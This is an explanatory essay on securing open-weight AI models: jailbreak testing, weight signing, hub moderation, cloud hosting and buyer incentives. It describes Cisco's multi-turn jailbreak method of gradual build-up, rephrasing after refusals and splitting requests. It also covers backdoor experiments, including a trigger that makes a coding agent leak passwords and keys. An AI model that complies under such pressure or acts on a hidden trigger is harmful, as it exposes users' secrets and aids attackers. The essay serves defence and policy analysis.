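Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports controlled tests of eight open-weight models, one each from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai. The researchers used automated software to send harmful requests, first as single prompts and then over several turns of conversation. In the longer conversations, the software could build up to a request gradually, rephrase it after a refusal or split it into harmless-looking parts. The researchers did not alter the models' weights.

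The longer attacks succeeded about 26% of the time against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT and 93% of the time against Mistral's Large-2. Across the models, they succeeded roughly two to ten times as often as single prompts. Meta's Llama had one of the largest gaps. The researchers suggest that this is because Meta leaves much of the safety work to the companies that build on Llama, while Google put more emphasis on safety training. That is plausible, but a comparison of eight models that differ in many other ways isn't enough to establish it.

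A company that deploys a chatbot should take these results seriously, because its customers will have long conversations with it. The results are less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Even if a model refused harmful requests throughout every conversation, fine-tuning could still remove its refusals, and Gemma-3-1B-IT is so small that it could give an attacker little help even when it complied. No developer is known to have changed a model or a release because of the study.

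### What vendors gain

Cisco sells a product that filters what goes into and out of AI models, so it benefits when customers learn that built-in refusals fail. CrowdStrike's advice after the ARTEX attacks included installing detection software such as its own Falcon. Its report also describes the operator telling the agents to look for Windows computers without Falcon, a detail that is useful but also promotes the product.

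Both companies have also supported open weights. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* lists CrowdStrike among the first signatories of the July letter defending open-weight models, and the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* says that Cisco signed too. CrowdStrike also belongs to a coalition that helps Nvidia improve its own open models, which compete with DeepSeek's. Vendors can gain when there are more open models and when people worry more about them. They therefore have a reason to report dangers that their products address, and less reason to conclude that a developer should have kept its weights private.

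The vendors' measurements can still be accurate. Microsoft and Google have also found ARTEX in real attacks, and CrowdStrike published technical traces that other organisations can look for on their networks. Outsiders can download the models Cisco tested and try similar attacks. It makes sense to trust vendors' observations more than their advice on what to buy.

### Checking where a model came from

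On 16 October Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Michael Scovetta of Microsoft introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). The guidance groups 30 specific types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance that tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should confirm which file it has before testing what the model does. Otherwise a bank might test the official version of a model while one of its engineers installs a repackaged copy with weaker safeguards. The copy could perform just as well on ordinary work, so the bank might not notice.

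Cryptographic signing makes the first check possible:

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing even one weight produces a different code.
2. The developer lists the codes and signs the list with a private key.
3. The person who downloads the model recalculates the codes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the files or the list have changed, the check fails.

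A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key's holder signed. It does not show that they are safe.

| What happened | Result of checking against the developer's key | What the user learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the files after release | Fails | Existing test results may not apply |
| The developer published a model with a backdoor | Passes | Nothing |
| A thief used the developer's key to sign a bad file | Passes | Nothing, and the origin is false |
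| Someone removed the refusals and signed the new copy with another key | Fails | The other signature shows only who signed it |
| The developer never signed the model | No check is possible | The guidance says to record an open risk |

Signing a model still makes it easier to hold someone responsible. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. It also proposes signed records of how a model has changed over its lifetime. Nvidia already signs the models on its hub, NGC, and says NGC is the first major model hub to do so.

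Companies also need to test how models behave, because signature checks don't catch every backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the model encountered a trigger while working as a coding agent, it revealed the project's passwords and keys. A signature check would have exposed the copy if someone had presented it as Alibaba's original, but it would not have helped if Alibaba had planted the backdoor or if the user trusted whoever signed the altered copy.

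Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft's *Security management* page describes a scanner meant to detect such backdoors in large numbers of models. Hubs usually scan for a simpler danger, hidden code that can run when someone opens a model file in the older pickle format. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

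An accurate label may still leave out part of a model's history. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models started from Qwen weights. A ministry that banned Chinese models could therefore buy one of these from an American company without realising it was built on a Chinese model. Cisco compares models' weights and behaviour to look for shared origins after further training. If these methods prove reliable, a hub could also use them to recognise altered copies of a dangerous model under new names.

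The guidance is for deployers, and there is no evidence yet that it has changed a release. A later project could reach developers more directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench on 1 December, with tools for both testing models and training them to be safer. The research company Artificial Analysis uses the same risk categories in a public safety index. The index tests harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a developer can't score well just by making its model refuse everything. A poor ranking might persuade some developers to improve their models' refusals, but the index would need to test models with their safeguards removed to reveal much about the risks of publishing weights.

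### What a hub can do

Hugging Face's rules forbid illegal material, malicious software, and sexual content that involves children or people who have not consented. The company can restrict or remove models that break these rules. Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring people to share their contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. In June 2022 Hugging Face first restricted and then blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board known for racism.

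Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers advertise that they have removed the refusals, so it has not treated this as a reason to ban a model. There is a good case for allowing many of them, since researchers study them and Hugging Face's own security team had trouble with models that refused to read an attack log. The case is much weaker for a stripped copy of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A sensible rule would depend on what the model can do, leaving stripped copies of weak models freely available and gating or banning those of the most dangerous ones. To apply this rule, Hugging Face would need worst-case test results, which few developers publish.

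Removing a model from a hub works best before many people have downloaded it. Suppose an altered model gets 500 downloads a day, and one in every 1,000 people who download it would upload it elsewhere after a ban. If the hub removes the model after one day, there is about a 61% chance that nobody will re-upload it. After 30 days, 15,000 people have the file, and the hub can expect about 15 re-uploads. Automatic checks at upload would therefore help much more than a careful review a month later.

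Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when Runway, the company that had uploaded it, deleted its main page from Hugging Face in August 2024. Runway did not publicly explain why, so it's unclear whether it was responding to researchers' earlier calls to stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards against making sexual images of children. Other users soon offered copies, including on Hugging Face, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model still circulates widely.

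The deletion broke programs that downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, and some of their developers may have switched to a newer model. But anyone who wanted version 1.5 could still find it in a few minutes. Hugging Face could have made that harder by blocking identical files, which are easy to detect with the kind of cryptographic hash used in signing. Changing a single weight would have defeated this block, so the hub would also have needed a way to recognise near-copies.

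### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In December, Infosecurity Magazine still described the purchase as expected. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to leave the hub open. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, will own the largest site for distributing models.

Nvidia could extend its signing system from NGC to a much larger hub, so that users could easily see whether a copy of GLM-5.3 came from Z.ai or from someone else. Nvidia could also pay for more staff to review dangerous uploads.

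However, Nvidia would have a financial reason to keep models available because, as Axios points out, it benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. It also publishes its own Nemotron models, so it would be setting rules for its competitors. If it restricted access to a Chinese model, outsiders might struggle to tell whether the decision was a reasonable safety measure, a way to help Nemotron or a response to pressure from Washington. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell its most advanced chips in some countries, which may make it more willing than an independent Hugging Face to do what officials ask.

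Nvidia could reduce these doubts by publishing Hugging Face's rules for dangerous models, listing each removal with a reason, and letting an outside panel hear appeals. The same rules would have to apply to Nvidia's own Nemotron models. There is no evidence so far that the purchase has changed how Hugging Face treats any model.

### What cloud hosts choose

A cloud company can refuse to offer a model, but it loses business if its rivals offer it. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within about ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to customers. On 31 January Cisco reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, but both cloud companies kept offering it. They could reasonably argue that customers were safer using R1 on a monitored American service than on a private machine, and they could add their own filters.

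Cloud hosts can also inspect models before offering them. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes how Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue for malicious code, backdoors and signs of tampering. These checks benefit Microsoft's customers, but a model can pass them all and still be very good at hacking.

A cloud host's control depends on what it sells. If it sells the model's answers, it can watch for unusual activity. An account that sent hacking commands every few seconds, as ARTEX did, should attract attention, although coding agents also send long streams of commands. If it rents out bare machines instead, customers can install any weights they like, and the host normally doesn't read their prompts. It could still check customers' identities and act on reports of attacks.

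Cloud companies have more influence over models the size of Kimi K3, because few hackers can afford to run them on their own hardware. Hosts could agree not to offer copies of such models with the safeguards removed, and to verify customers who rent enough chips to run one. But a criminal could use a host in a country with looser rules, and competition law might limit what the companies can agree to.

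Some companies go further and change the model. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University published an altered version of DeepSeek's R1. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it performed within 1% of the original on several tests of ability. It blocked nearly all of 14 common types of harmful request, but did much worse against attempts to get around its safeguards. "Safe" also meant avoiding politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek does not seem to have taken part, and its own weights stayed available, so the changes affected only people who used Huawei's version.

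### How buyers could reward safer releases

Cost is a strong reason for businesses to choose open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* gives cost as the main reason American companies use Chinese models.

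With savings this large, buyers can afford to pay for safety. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a closed model and could switch to an open one for $1 million. If a better-tested open model cost 20% more, or $1.2 million, the company would still save 88%. The extra $200,000 might pay for hosting from a developer that had commissioned an outside audit.

The difficulty is that most buyers want protection from risks to themselves. A bank worries that a model will leak its data or contain a backdoor. It loses nothing directly when a stranger uses another copy of the same model to attack a hospital. What a buyer asks for therefore matters:

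| Condition of purchase | Protects the buyer | Reduces misuse by others |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Yes | Hardly |
| Tests of refusals in long conversations | Yes | A little, where people use unmodified copies |
| Prompt notice of flaws and updates | Yes | A little |
| Tests with safeguards removed, published before the weights | A little | Yes, if a bad result can stop the release |
| Early access for defenders | Somewhat, if the buyer uses the software they repair | Yes |

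Without outside pressure, companies will probably concentrate on the first three. The AI Transparency Initiative, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November, fits this pattern. It brings together more than 40 organisations, including large buyers such as Mastercard and Volvo Cars, to develop open standards for AI. The announcement is mostly about tracing what AI agents do with a company's data and tools. Tracing would help a buyer investigate an accident, but it would not help anyone decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

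Public buyers have more reason to ask for the last two, because a government pays for some of the damage when a hospital is attacked or a disease spreads. A health ministry could require tests with the safeguards removed from any developer that wanted to sell it hosting or support. To affect the release decision, the ministry would have to apply this condition to every model the developer publishes. Otherwise the developer could test the version it sells to the ministry and put an untested one on Hugging Face.

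If the tests and an audit cost a developer $3 million, and it earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of hosting sales, it would need $15 million in extra sales to cover them. One hospital could not offer that much business, but several ministries or large banks using the same contract terms might. The terms would have less effect on a developer that earns little from hosting, and none on someone who uploads a copy with its safeguards removed for free.
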